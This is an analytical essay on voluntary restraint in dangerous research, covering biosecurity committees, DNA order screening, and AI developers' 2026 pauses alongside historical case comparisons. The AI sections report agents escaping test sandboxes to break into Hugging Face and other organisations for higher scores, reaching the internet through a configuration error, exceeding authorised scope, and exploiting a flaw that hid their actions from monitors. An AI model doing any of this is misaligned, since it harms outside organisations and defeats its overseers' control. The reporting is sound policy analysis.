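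By March 2018 some German institutions had set up new committees, others used existing ones, and some had no plans to do either. Salloch found only anecdotal evidence of how the committees handled suspect projects, so nobody could say whether they had stopped or changed any dangerous research.

### What motivates life scientists to manage risk

Committees mostly see the projects that researchers bring to them, so they depend on researchers noticing a danger. Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025), in *Unmet Expectations*, surveyed 127 life scientists at a leading American university in early 2022. They asked how often a typical scientist in the field should consider a given risk, and how often the respondents considered it in their own laboratories. Few met the standard they had set for others:

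| Risk | Faculty who met their own standard | Students, postdocs and staff who did |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory accident | 3 of 6 | 4 of 19 |
| Deliberate misuse of materials | 1 of 7 | 1 of 24 |
| Misuse of shared information | 4 of 6 | 4 of 22 |

The groups are very small, and most respondents worked with fairly harmless organisms, so some had good reason not to think about misuse often. Still, most respondents themselves accepted an unofficial responsibility for all three risks, including 93 per cent for the misuse of information. Only 7 per cent had received any training on that risk, compared with 70 per cent for accidents. Most thought career pressures discouraged scientists from considering risks or made no difference, and only seven people thought these pressures encouraged it.

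*Motivating Proactive Biorisk Management*, an earlier review by Greene, Palmer and Relman, describes similar attitudes to ordinary safety rules. Laboratory scientists most often blamed competing priorities and apathy for poor safety. In three studies, between 25 and 38 per cent of laboratory researchers said they had experienced an accident and not reported it. Life scientists also strongly prefer to manage dual-use risks themselves. But the review points out that most of their arguments against outside rules, for example that misuse is unlikely or that nobody can stop research, apply equally to self-regulation. Some scientists may favour self-regulation because they expect it to place no demands on them.

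Training in safety procedures won't change that, so the review suggests giving people reasons to use what they learn. Leaders could celebrate staff who report problems. Safety officers could make friendly visits to laboratories to ask about risks, not to audit. The University of Wisconsin–Madison already makes such visits. In a related experiment on research ethics, junior scientists helped lead discussions about who should be named as an author on papers. Four months later, many more laboratory members reported using a formal authorship policy. Agreeing on authorship is a much smaller sacrifice than abandoning an experiment, though, and Greene and colleagues had little evidence that any such method changes how scientists handle dangerous work.

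Timing may help more than persuasion. In the 2025 survey, respondents rated the burden of dealing with information risks at 2.4 out of 5 when designing a project and 3.3 when writing it up, so review before funding comes when restraint is least burdensome. *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity and Biosafety Risks*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, sets out a procedure in which funders filter out low-risk proposals with a few questions and examine the rest in detail. Applicants whose work could cause widespread harm must show, among other things, that no safer research could achieve the same public health aims. A funder can refuse to pay, which makes its review much stronger than a colleague's advice, but it can't stop an applicant who finds the money elsewhere.

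### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Many biologists order custom-made DNA from specialist companies, which gives those companies a chance to stop a dangerous project, whatever the customer's intentions. To screen an order, a company compares the requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins and checks that the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA.

Leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common screening protocol, a year before the US government published its own voluntary guidance. The consortium estimates that its members account for about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. Tests have found gaps in voluntary screening.

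A supplier that screens can also lose customers to one that doesn't. Suppose each can make a piece of DNA for 90 and screening adds 5. The supplier that screens loses money at any price below 95, while the other can charge 93 and still make 3. Honest customers gain nothing for themselves from being screened, and may have to answer questions and wait longer. As DNA gets cheaper to make, screening becomes a larger share of the price. If production costs fell to 20 and screening still cost 5, screening would raise costs by a quarter. People with bad intentions would also seek out suppliers that don't screen, so a protocol covering 80 per cent of the market may prevent much less than 80 per cent of the danger.

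Governments can remove this disadvantage by restricting which suppliers buyers may use. A US framework issued in 2024 required federally funded researchers to use suppliers that screened orders. A supplier that skipped the checks would lose those customers, however low its price. The requirement took effect on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, the executive order on gain-of-function research required officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. They missed the deadline, which left researchers and suppliers unsure what the government would eventually require.

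Rules for buyers cover only those who need federal money, so legislators have proposed regulating suppliers. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening of DNA orders compulsory in the European Union. A US Senate bill introduced in early 2026 would have the Department of Commerce write rules for American suppliers. Until such laws take effect, screening depends on companies' own policies and on what funders demand. Britain's 2024 guidance is voluntary, and NTI advises funders to have laboratories order DNA from companies that check both sequences and customers.

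Most established suppliers have reason to welcome a screening law that also binds their cheaper rivals. But a law can be too rigid, because the list of worrying sequences changes as biologists learn more. Legislators could require screening and leave the technical standard to a body that can update it quickly.

### Expertise and self-interest

DNA screening illustrates the best arguments for self-regulation. The companies understood the technology, acted before the government did, and could revise their protocol without waiting for a legislature. The oil-spill commission made a similar case for industry inspectors, arguing that a government agency could never match the industry's expertise. The same applies to a new field of biology, where perhaps a few dozen people can judge what an experiment might produce.

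But those few dozen people are colleagues, rivals or former students of the researcher proposing the experiment. They may share the researcher's optimism, and they will want lenient treatment when their own projects come up. In trade associations, competition law also often stops companies from jointly punishing a competitor. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a member's conduct but have no stake in excusing it.

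INPO's example suggests a division of work in which people from the industry inspect, because they know what to look for, and the regulator and the insurer supply most of the threat. The arrangement depends on some secrecy, since operators are more candid with inspectors who don't report every fault to the government. That secrecy makes it hard for the public to check whether INPO is too lenient. The regulator and INPO also prepared the country's latest international safety report together, according to the title page of NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026). Such close cooperation may be sensible, but it may also make the regulator slow to contradict INPO.

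Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens could inspect one another in the same way, with funders and national authorities enforcing the results. This would work best for laboratories that need a licence or a public grant. If a laboratory had private money and worked in a country with no relevant law, inspectors who found something dangerous could only ask it to stop.

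## Voluntary restraint by AI developers

The companies that build the most capable AI systems pay for their own research, so no public funder can set conditions on it the way the NIH does in biology. Few laws limit what they may train. Most of their restraint has therefore been voluntary. In 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, each paused some of their work after their systems broke into someone else's computers. Both later held back other work for other reasons, but the field as a whole never stopped.

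### Early attempts, 2017 to 2023

The Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers and entrepreneurs to Asilomar in January 2017, where they drew up 23 voluntary principles for their field. Thousands of people signed them. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, find many of the principles vague and object that the organisers, like those of the 1975 meeting on recombinant DNA, let the people who build a technology define its risks. The biologists had stopped some experiments before they met, but the AI researchers did not pause their work.

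In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time, because it feared that people would use it to produce spam and fake news. It published only a small version at first, then larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two researchers from Brown University had published their own replication of the full model. The staged release gave others nine months to study the smaller versions, but OpenAI could not have kept the technology to itself for much longer.

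In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. No major developer did. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company four months later.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair objection to using a six-month pause for alignment research. But developers could also have used the time to work out how to verify a pause. In 2026, more than a thousand AI employees wrote that nobody yet had the tools to do this.

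### Promises to pause

A company can also promise in advance to stop if its models become too dangerous. Anthropic did so in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which set out levels of danger and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if its models reached a level before the safeguards were ready, whatever its rivals did.

Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development.

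This is a version of the argument that someone else will do it anyway, and it has some force in a field where several companies are close together. But if two companies are level, neither has a significant lead, so both would carry on under such a rule however dangerous their models were. Companies are also most tempted to cut corners when the race is close. In Anthropic's defence, a promise that it would have broken under pressure was worth little, and the new policy commits it to publishing reports on the risks of its models.

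OpenAI's charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), contains an older promise to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building human-level AI before OpenAI does. OpenAI judges whether a rival qualifies, so the promise binds it only if it approves of the rival's values and approach to safety.

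### The letter of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, on a set of hacking problems. The agents escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and broke into at least two companies to try to score higher, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). One was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July.

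A week later, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They were worried mainly about the automation of AI research, which might speed up progress until nobody could understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow that progress. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, but none of them promised to slow down. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company, but placed the need for it "at some point in the future" (statement reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

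The signatories also disagreed about what they wanted. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because a plan was better than a panicked response to a crisis. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, valued the letter for creating "common knowledge" that the companies might need to coordinate. Such knowledge would help in an assurance game. Leo Gao of OpenAI, quoted in Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*, wrote that no individual actor was willing to stop alone. His remark fits both an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma, and a letter would not be enough to solve a prisoner's dilemma.

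### Pauses after a company's own incidents

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the Hugging Face attack had forced the company to pause training. OpenAI gave details in *Path to Astra* (2026). KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reported that Anthropic then reviewed 141,000 of its own test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. Anthropic described its own pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI stopped work again in September. At the end of that month, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

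| Pause in 2026 | Preceding incident | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–August | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models it meant to release, and its largest planned run | Two weeks; the largest run until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Claude's break-ins at three organisations | External cybersecurity tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks |
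| OpenAI, September | A research model's use of a configuration error to reach the internet | Training of its most capable models, and their use with software tools | 11 days |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which the model overstepped its authorised scope | A public release planned for October | Open-ended |

OpenAI's September pause in training is the best documented. The company had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown software flaws and new routes to the internet. OpenAI fixed these problems and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It therefore had a specific task to complete during the pause and a way to test the result.

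But OpenAI also designed the test, judged the result and decided when to resume, and it announced all this three weeks later. Outsiders could not check most of it. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI safety, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had repaired the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

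These stoppages are weak evidence that AI companies will restrain themselves for the public's sake. A company that has lost control of its agents has its own reasons to stop, since the agents might attack someone else and the company might have to pay for the damage. It also loses little by stopping for 11 days. Its rivals keep working, so the field hardly slows down. In these respects the pauses are more like closing a contaminated laboratory than like the recombinant DNA moratorium, in which researchers stopped work together without having had an accident.

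Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost OpenAI more, because an unreleased model earns nothing from customers. But withholding a release protects the public mainly from misuse by customers. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased, so a company can still have a serious accident with a model it has decided not to sell.

### The September pledges and the White House accord

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, shortly after one of Anthropic's researchers resigned with a warning about the dangers of AI. He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet.

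He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, as some banks do for government supervisors. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

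Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. By late November, outside evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. Evaluators could make future promises to pause much more believable, because they could see from inside the company whether training had stopped. But they are in a weaker position than the industry inspectors at American nuclear plants, who are backed by a regulator and an insurer. Evaluators can report an AI company that ignores them, but no authority has to act on the report.

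On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an external auditor and put a board committee in charge. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a method of testing. The accord is voluntary and has no end date. It concerns how safely companies develop AI rather than how fast, so a company could comply fully without slowing down.

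### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of development, from November until at least January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and make its weights, the learned values needed to copy it, harder to steal. It was also holding back the general release of some newer models until it could detect misuse better.

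*OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller research projects continued, which would make up for some of the lost time. Dozens of engineers moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were to follow. The delay therefore does more than postpone work, provided that these employees don't move back in January.

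Anthropic also adopted a speed limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art, it won't use that model in research to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days, and to let a qualified agency extend the period.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He compares Amodei to a driver near the edge of the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when he ought to stop. Häggström assumes there will be six more generations of models before AI becomes critically dangerous, which he calls optimistic. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, while six of 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter in both cases,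 because researchers could keep working with the previous model.

Outsiders also had trouble confirming the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date. The post nevertheless accepts that something was delayed, because the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. It is less convinced that the delay was much of a sacrifice, since Anthropic released two new models on 9 November, just before the listing. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent when the essay appeared. An index provider was adding the stock that day, so the essay may not explain the rise, but investors evidently didn't regard a six-week delay as a disaster.

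Even so, the delay is the best example of voluntary restraint by an AI developer in 2026. No accident forced Anthropic to act, and it did not wait for its rivals to agree. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded the same day by proposing flexible limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, but UA.News does not report a matching delay. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google had presumably trained them earlier, so the releases don't prove that it ignored the calls to slow down, but they show why Anthropic might fear falling behind.

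### Pressures on the companies

Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, the most any company had raised in a stock market listing. It warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could reduce revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors. It had already withheld one of its strongest models, Mythos, from release between February and June. Amodei later wrote that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Shareholders may be less patient with the next such decision than the company's founders were.

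Governments can also penalise restraint. The US Defense Department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let its technology be used in domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI and Google were negotiating to take up the arrangement Anthropic had rejected, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The dispute was about the use of finished models, not research, but the incentives were similar, because the company that held back was penalised and its rivals stood to gain the business.

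Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their employers to resist the military's demands. Staff have unusual influence in this industry because few people can do the work and any of the companies would hire them. Amodei describes how Anthropic uses this influence. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few candidates have done so, other companies become much more interested in the practice. Attracting candidates this way is a reward for restraint, R in the choice inequality, and it doesn't require a jury to decide who deserves it.

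Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but suspects that some candidates name whatever they think will help them fit in at Anthropic. He also argues that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to build more powerful AI as well as a competition over safety, and that even its own standards are far too low. The objection about the race is the more serious one for restraint, because a company that must stay near the front to influence others can never slow down much on its own.

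Lawsuits are another reason for caution. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and some of those organisations could presumably sue. Amodei wants courts to keep holding developers responsible for harm when the developers fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every AI safety law. But as with laboratories that work on pandemic viruses, liability does little to discourage companies from risking accidents too large for them to pay for.

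### Whether the developers can coordinate

Only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced models, and their leading researchers know one another. That makes agreement easier than in influenza research, where laboratories in many countries could do the disputed experiments. The response to Amodei's September essay shows that the companies can agree quickly, at least in public.

Having few developers helps only if each is likely to keep its word. If each of four developers independently had an even chance of carrying on, there would be a 94 per cent chance that at least one did. Amodei likewise argues that under self-regulation a single company that doesn't comply could endanger the public, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The people who gave up work on mirror life also had much less to lose than AI developers, since nobody was yet making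 money from it.

Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals who agree to delay their products may be breaking rules against restricting supply, whatever their motive. An article in Lawfare argues that a coordinated pause may be the industry's most valuable safety measure and also the kind of cooperation most likely to cause antitrust trouble. It calls on policymakers to protect such cooperation more clearly. Anthropic has likewise asked regulators for guidance on what is allowed. The legal risk is real, but it also gives a company that doesn't want to stop an excuse, which official guidance would remove.

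Rivalry between states is harder to overcome. Amodei writes that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but at most a quarter of a lead over China of six months or more. A single short pause by all the American companies would therefore leave most of their lead over China intact. Repeated waits of 60 to 90 days could use up the whole lead, unless slower American progress also slowed the Chinese companies that learn from it. Amodei would combine the waits with tighter controls on exports of advanced chips. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that critics in China already call the American proposals a "Cold War tactic", and tighter controls are unlikely to change their minds.

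### The case against slowing down

Some people think the developers shouldn't slow down even if they can. The most obvious reason is that slowing down would delay the benefits of AI. Amodei expects it to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the cures, a great many people would die because of a year's delay. He accepts some delay because he thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, but he calls a complete stop "infeasible and undesirable". He also expects carefully built AI to be one of the best defences against AI that others build carelessly, which it can't be if the careful developers fall behind.

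Other critics distrust the people who would enforce a slowdown. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expects rules for the leading laboratories to favour companies that can afford many lawyers, which would let established companies shut out newcomers. Amodei's proposals would apply only to the most advanced developers, so a small company would escape them until it caught up. It would then face costs that the established companies had not borne while they were growing, and rules that they had helped to write.

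## What comparisons of past cases say about the conditions for success

Several writers have compared earlier technologies to see whether AI developers, or anyone else, could hold back from something both dangerous and valuable. Some found more restraint in history than they expected, while others concluded that restraint depends on conditions that AI lacks. They disagree partly because they count different things as success.

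### Measures of success

An attempt to restrain hazardous research can stop the work, delay it, make it safer, or preserve public trust in the researchers. The recombinant DNA moratorium delayed some experiments by seven months, led to safer laboratories, and kept enough trust that Congress never passed a law to limit the research. It stopped very little of the work, so someone who thought biologists should never combine DNA from different species would consider it a failure.

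A rule can also achieve its immediate aim but make the work harder to supervise. Cook-Deegan describes an example in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for the US bioethics commission that considered human cloning in 1997. For most of the previous 23 years, the US government had refused to fund research on in vitro fertilisation and riskier research on fetuses. Scientists mostly respected the ban, but private clinics carried on with money from patients and donors. A congressional agency observed in 1988 that the government had given up its most direct means of preventing bad practice. The 2026 US ban on funding dangerous gain-of-function research could have a similar effect, although institutions that receive federal life-science money must report their private projects.

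Vermeer, who compared AI with four earlier technologies, says governance has failed when someone breaches the controls and most people consider the result bad. By that test, governance succeeded for recombinant DNA and failed for He Jiankui's gene-edited babies. But under this definition, governance can never fail in a field without controls. The AI companies that ignored the 2023 call for a six-month pause broke no rule, so their decision doesn't count as a failure of governance.

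### Technologies left unbuilt

*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, covers the widest range of cases. It lists technologies that people delayed or abandoned even though many at the time thought them inevitable. States gave up most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they considered or began. No one built the bomb that the physicist Edward Teller planned, which would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

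Maas concludes that the record of restraint is imperfect but better than self-interest alone would predict. He thinks people underrate it because a terrible weapon is easier to remember than one that nobody built. However, he attributes only a few of the decisions to treaties, reputation, public pressure or real concern about risks. Others came from cost, political infighting or a belief that the technology wouldn't work. His list is good evidence that technologies aren't inevitable, but much weaker evidence that people will give one up because it is dangerous.

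AI Impacts, a research group, looked for cases where the temptation to use a technology was large. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, summarises three case studies by his colleague Jeffrey Heninger. The first is solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Korzekwa estimates that it could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth as much, yet opposition from climate scientists and activists has blocked even small experiments. The second is nuclear power, which many countries have banned or made very expensive. The third is human challenge trials, which infect volunteers on purpose to test a vaccine. They might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but ethics committees and medical norms hindered them.

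These sums are rough. Korzekwa puts the cost of blocking nuclear power at tens of billions of dollars a year in some cases, while AI Impacts' own list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, gives $1 billion to $10 billion.

A larger problem is that the sums measure what society lost, while V in the choice inequality is what the decision-maker gains. A trillion-dollar benefit to everyone else may add very little to V. A drug company that had released a vaccine two months earlier, for example, would have saved many lives but might not have sold many more doses. Korzekwa admits that nobody knows who could have captured the value, and calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show resistance to temptation.

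Korzekwa's evidence on the influence of scientists is more useful. Research communities are small, and officials and the public tend to defer to them while a technology is new. Climate scientists treated geoengineering as taboo for years. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, who was influential in the field, published a paper on it, and within two years the number of papers on the subject had risen more than twentyfold. Other causes, such as growing alarm about the climate, may have contributed. But if Korzekwa is right, taboos are a fragile safeguard, because one prestigious scientist can end a taboo as well as sustain it.

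The other two cases depended on rules as well as norms. Korzekwa points out that regulators get blamed if they approve something harmful but get little credit if they approve something good, so they have a strong reason to refuse. This can make restraint last, whether or not it is wise. Korzekwa considers public support for the current nuclear safety rules "gravely mistaken".

He expects norms to constrain AI less easily. Inspectors would soon recognise a nuclear plant under construction, but they might not be able to tell a data centre training a new AI from one updating a search engine. Partial success may also be worth less. Halving the number of nuclear plants roughly halves the waste, while a single AI system might cause a global disaster.

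### How scientists judged their own risks

AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* describes the few cases it found in which researchers faced that possibility. During the Manhattan Project, physicists worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. According to the writer Pearl Buck, the physicist Arthur Compton said he would have stopped if the chance had been more than about three in a million. Hans Bethe, another leader of the project, later said ignition was impossible.

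In 1999 the public feared that a new particle collider in New York State might destroy the Earth. A group of physicists calculated that the chance of one such disaster was below two in a hundred million and called this limit "safe and stringent". Adrian Kent, another physicist, objected that with six billion people alive, even that chance amounted to 120 expected deaths. He wrote that nobody would allow the experiment if it were certain to kill 120 people. He wanted experts with no stake in an experiment to help decide how much risk was acceptable well before the experiment began.

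In a survey of AI researchers, the median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5 to 10 per cent, at least 15,000 times Compton's limit. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the respondents were forecasting the effects of a whole technology, not setting a limit on acceptable risk. The physicists could also calculate their risks from well-tested theory, while AI researchers have no agreed method for calculating theirs.

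In three of the cases, scientists disagreed about how large the risk was, and some of them asked for a moratorium. The biologists got one in 1974, but the AI researchers did not, nor did astronomers who feared that sending messages into space might attract hostile aliens. Uncertainty about a risk therefore gives scientists a reason to ask for a pause, but it isn't enough to make their colleagues agree.

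### What made self-regulation more likely

Vermeer compared nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He chose them mainly because influential people were already proposing to govern AI in similar ways, and because they differ from one another. His most useful comparison is within genetics, between recombinant DNA research and embryo editing. The recombinant DNA researchers were a small community with a narrow, technical question about safety, while embryo editing involved more people, more money and ethical disputes that no experiment could settle.

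He concludes that an AI moratorium is unlikely to succeed without agreement on the risks, though an incident that made the danger obvious might change this. The Hugging Face attack in 2026 was a partial test of that possibility. OpenAI paused some training in response, but the field as a whole carried on.

Loke, in *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, chose cases more systematically. He started with 20 leads, spent an hour or two on each, and scored them on whether private researchers or firms led the effort, whether it protected outsiders, and whether it concerned a technology. He then studied six cases in more detail. Attempts at self-regulation seemed more likely when:

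- people could see that the risk was real
- the government might step in
- the field was small
- gatekeepers such as journals or large customers supported restraint
- respected scientists supported it

No single factor was decisive. The threat of regulation, for example, seems to have played no part in the fission case. Loke warns that he had few cases, most of them from biotechnology, and is wary of inferring causes from them. His factors also partly explain why attempts at restraint begin, rather than whether they succeed.

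Cook-Deegan thinks scientists will accept a short delay much more readily than a permanent limit, especially once the danger looks speculative and the rewards are clear. He knew of no breach of the voluntary recombinant DNA moratorium, but he knew of two breaches of the later guidelines, one of them deliberate. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad. He gave up his post as head of department and lost several grants. The guidelines lasted because the NIH kept relaxing them as evidence of safety accumulated, which is an option only when the feared danger turns out to be small.

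### Five conditions from mirror life

A 2026 column in Mint, written by a lawyer, sets the most demanding conditions. It attributes the halt in mirror-life research to five circumstances: the field agreed that the harm would be uncontainable, no commercial capital had gone into the work, the community was small, no state had committed to being first, and the pioneers were willing to stop. The column argues that some scientists might still be pursuing the research if any of the five had been missing, and that AI meets none of them.

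Scientists have temporarily restrained research without agreeing that it could cause uncontainable harm, so such agreement is not a necessary condition for temporary restraint. AI Impacts reports that Paul Berg said in 2015 that his committee had privately thought the recombinant DNA experiments "probably had little or no risk". Influenza researchers paused their work for a year even though, according to Popular Science's *A New Moratorium on Research Into Engineered Avian Flu*, most agreed that it had to continue afterwards. Agreement about the harm matters more when scientists must give something up permanently.

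Stopping is easier when no commercial money is invested, but companies can still accept safeguards. Loke notes that large drug companies pressed the makers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders. A government can also overrule investors, as Italy did when it banned nuclear power. In neither case did companies voluntarily abandon a profitable product, which is closer to what people now ask of AI developers.

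Small fields agree more easily, but small size doesn't guarantee agreement. In 1939 physicists needed the cooperation of only a few laboratories, yet one refusal from Paris defeated the plan. A field doesn't have to be small if institutions can enforce a rule. Cook-Deegan finds that researchers throughout medicine respect the rules for experiments on people, although local review boards still let some unethical studies through.

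Rivalry between states can help or hinder restraint. Fear of Germany helped persuade American physicists to withhold their papers in 1940, but it also drove the government to build the bomb. After the war, atomic scientists had some early success in lobbying for civilian control, but Issues in Science and Technology recounts that they became targets of official intimidation during the Cold War. Rivalry takes the decision away from scientists, but it doesn't rule out restraint, because states sometimes give up weapons programmes themselves.

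Pioneers' willingness to stop comes closest to being a necessary condition when nobody can enforce a stop. But it is almost circular as an explanation, because it doesn't explain why they were willing. The mirror-life researchers, for example, had little to lose by stopping. The column is also too absolute about AI on this point. By September 2026 the heads of the leading companies were calling for a slower pace, though none offered to give up the goal.

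### Six cases side by side

In the table, a "substitute" is a safer way to get much of the benefit, and "visibility" is how easily others could notice that someone was still doing the work. Several entries are matters of judgment.

| Case | Agreement on danger | Size of field | Rivalry | Substitutes | Visibility | Enforcement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939–40 | Weak, then strong in wartime | Small | Laboratories, then states | Sharing papers privately | High if published | None, then journal editors | Secrecy failed, then held; research continued |
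| Recombinant DNA | Most accepted that nobody knew | Small | Laboratories | Weakened bacteria | High if published | None, then funding rules | Seven-month halt, then safer work |
| Influenza | Deeply divided | Small but worldwide | Laboratories | Disputed | High if published | None, then funding rules | One-year halt; later a US funding ban |
| Germline editing | Broad on safety, divided on ethics | Large | Scientists, now companies | Good for He Jiankui's stated aim | Low | Laws in many countries | Norm broken in 2018; companies now interested |
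| Mirror life | Strong among those who stopped | Small | Little so far | Good for most uses | Fairly high because of cost | Funders' refusals | Known work stopped |
| AI | Mixed | Few leading companies | Companies and states | Weaker models, at a loss | Low from outside | Very little | Brief company pauses; field continued |

Substitutes for hazardous research deserve more attention than the column gives them. In the recombinant DNA and mirror-life cases, scientists gave up a method or a distant goal and kept most of what they wanted. AI developers have no equally good alternative because they are selling greater capability.

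Germline editing is the main exception. He Jiankui had safer ways to protect children from HIV, and many scientists opposed what he did. By 2019, more than 30 countries prohibited such editing through laws, regulations or enforceable guidelines (Medical Xpress, 2019). If nobody acts on early warnings, one determined person can still go ahead despite a strong norm, good substitutes and laws against the research.

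Low visibility made that failure more likely, and it results partly from how science works. The law professor Henry Greely (2019) points out that confidentiality lets scientists share ideas without fear of being beaten to publication, and that people dislike informing on colleagues. Greely still thinks that those who knew about He Jiankui's plans should have reported him.

### Why the pattern may mislead

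Six cases can't establish which of the six conditions in the table matter, because even if each condition were simply present or absent, they could combine in 64 ways. The comparative studies also aren't independent. Vermeer, Loke, Cook-Deegan, AI Impacts and the Mint column all use recombinant DNA as a case, so their agreement that a small field helps is partly based on the same evidence.

Studying only cases where restraint succeeded can also make a common trait look like a cause of success. Suppose 80 small fields and 20 large ones could each do something dangerous, and a quarter of each group hold back. A historian who studied only the 25 successes would find that 20 came from small fields. She might wrongly conclude that small fields are better at restraint. To see that size made no difference, she would also need to study the 75 fields that went ahead.

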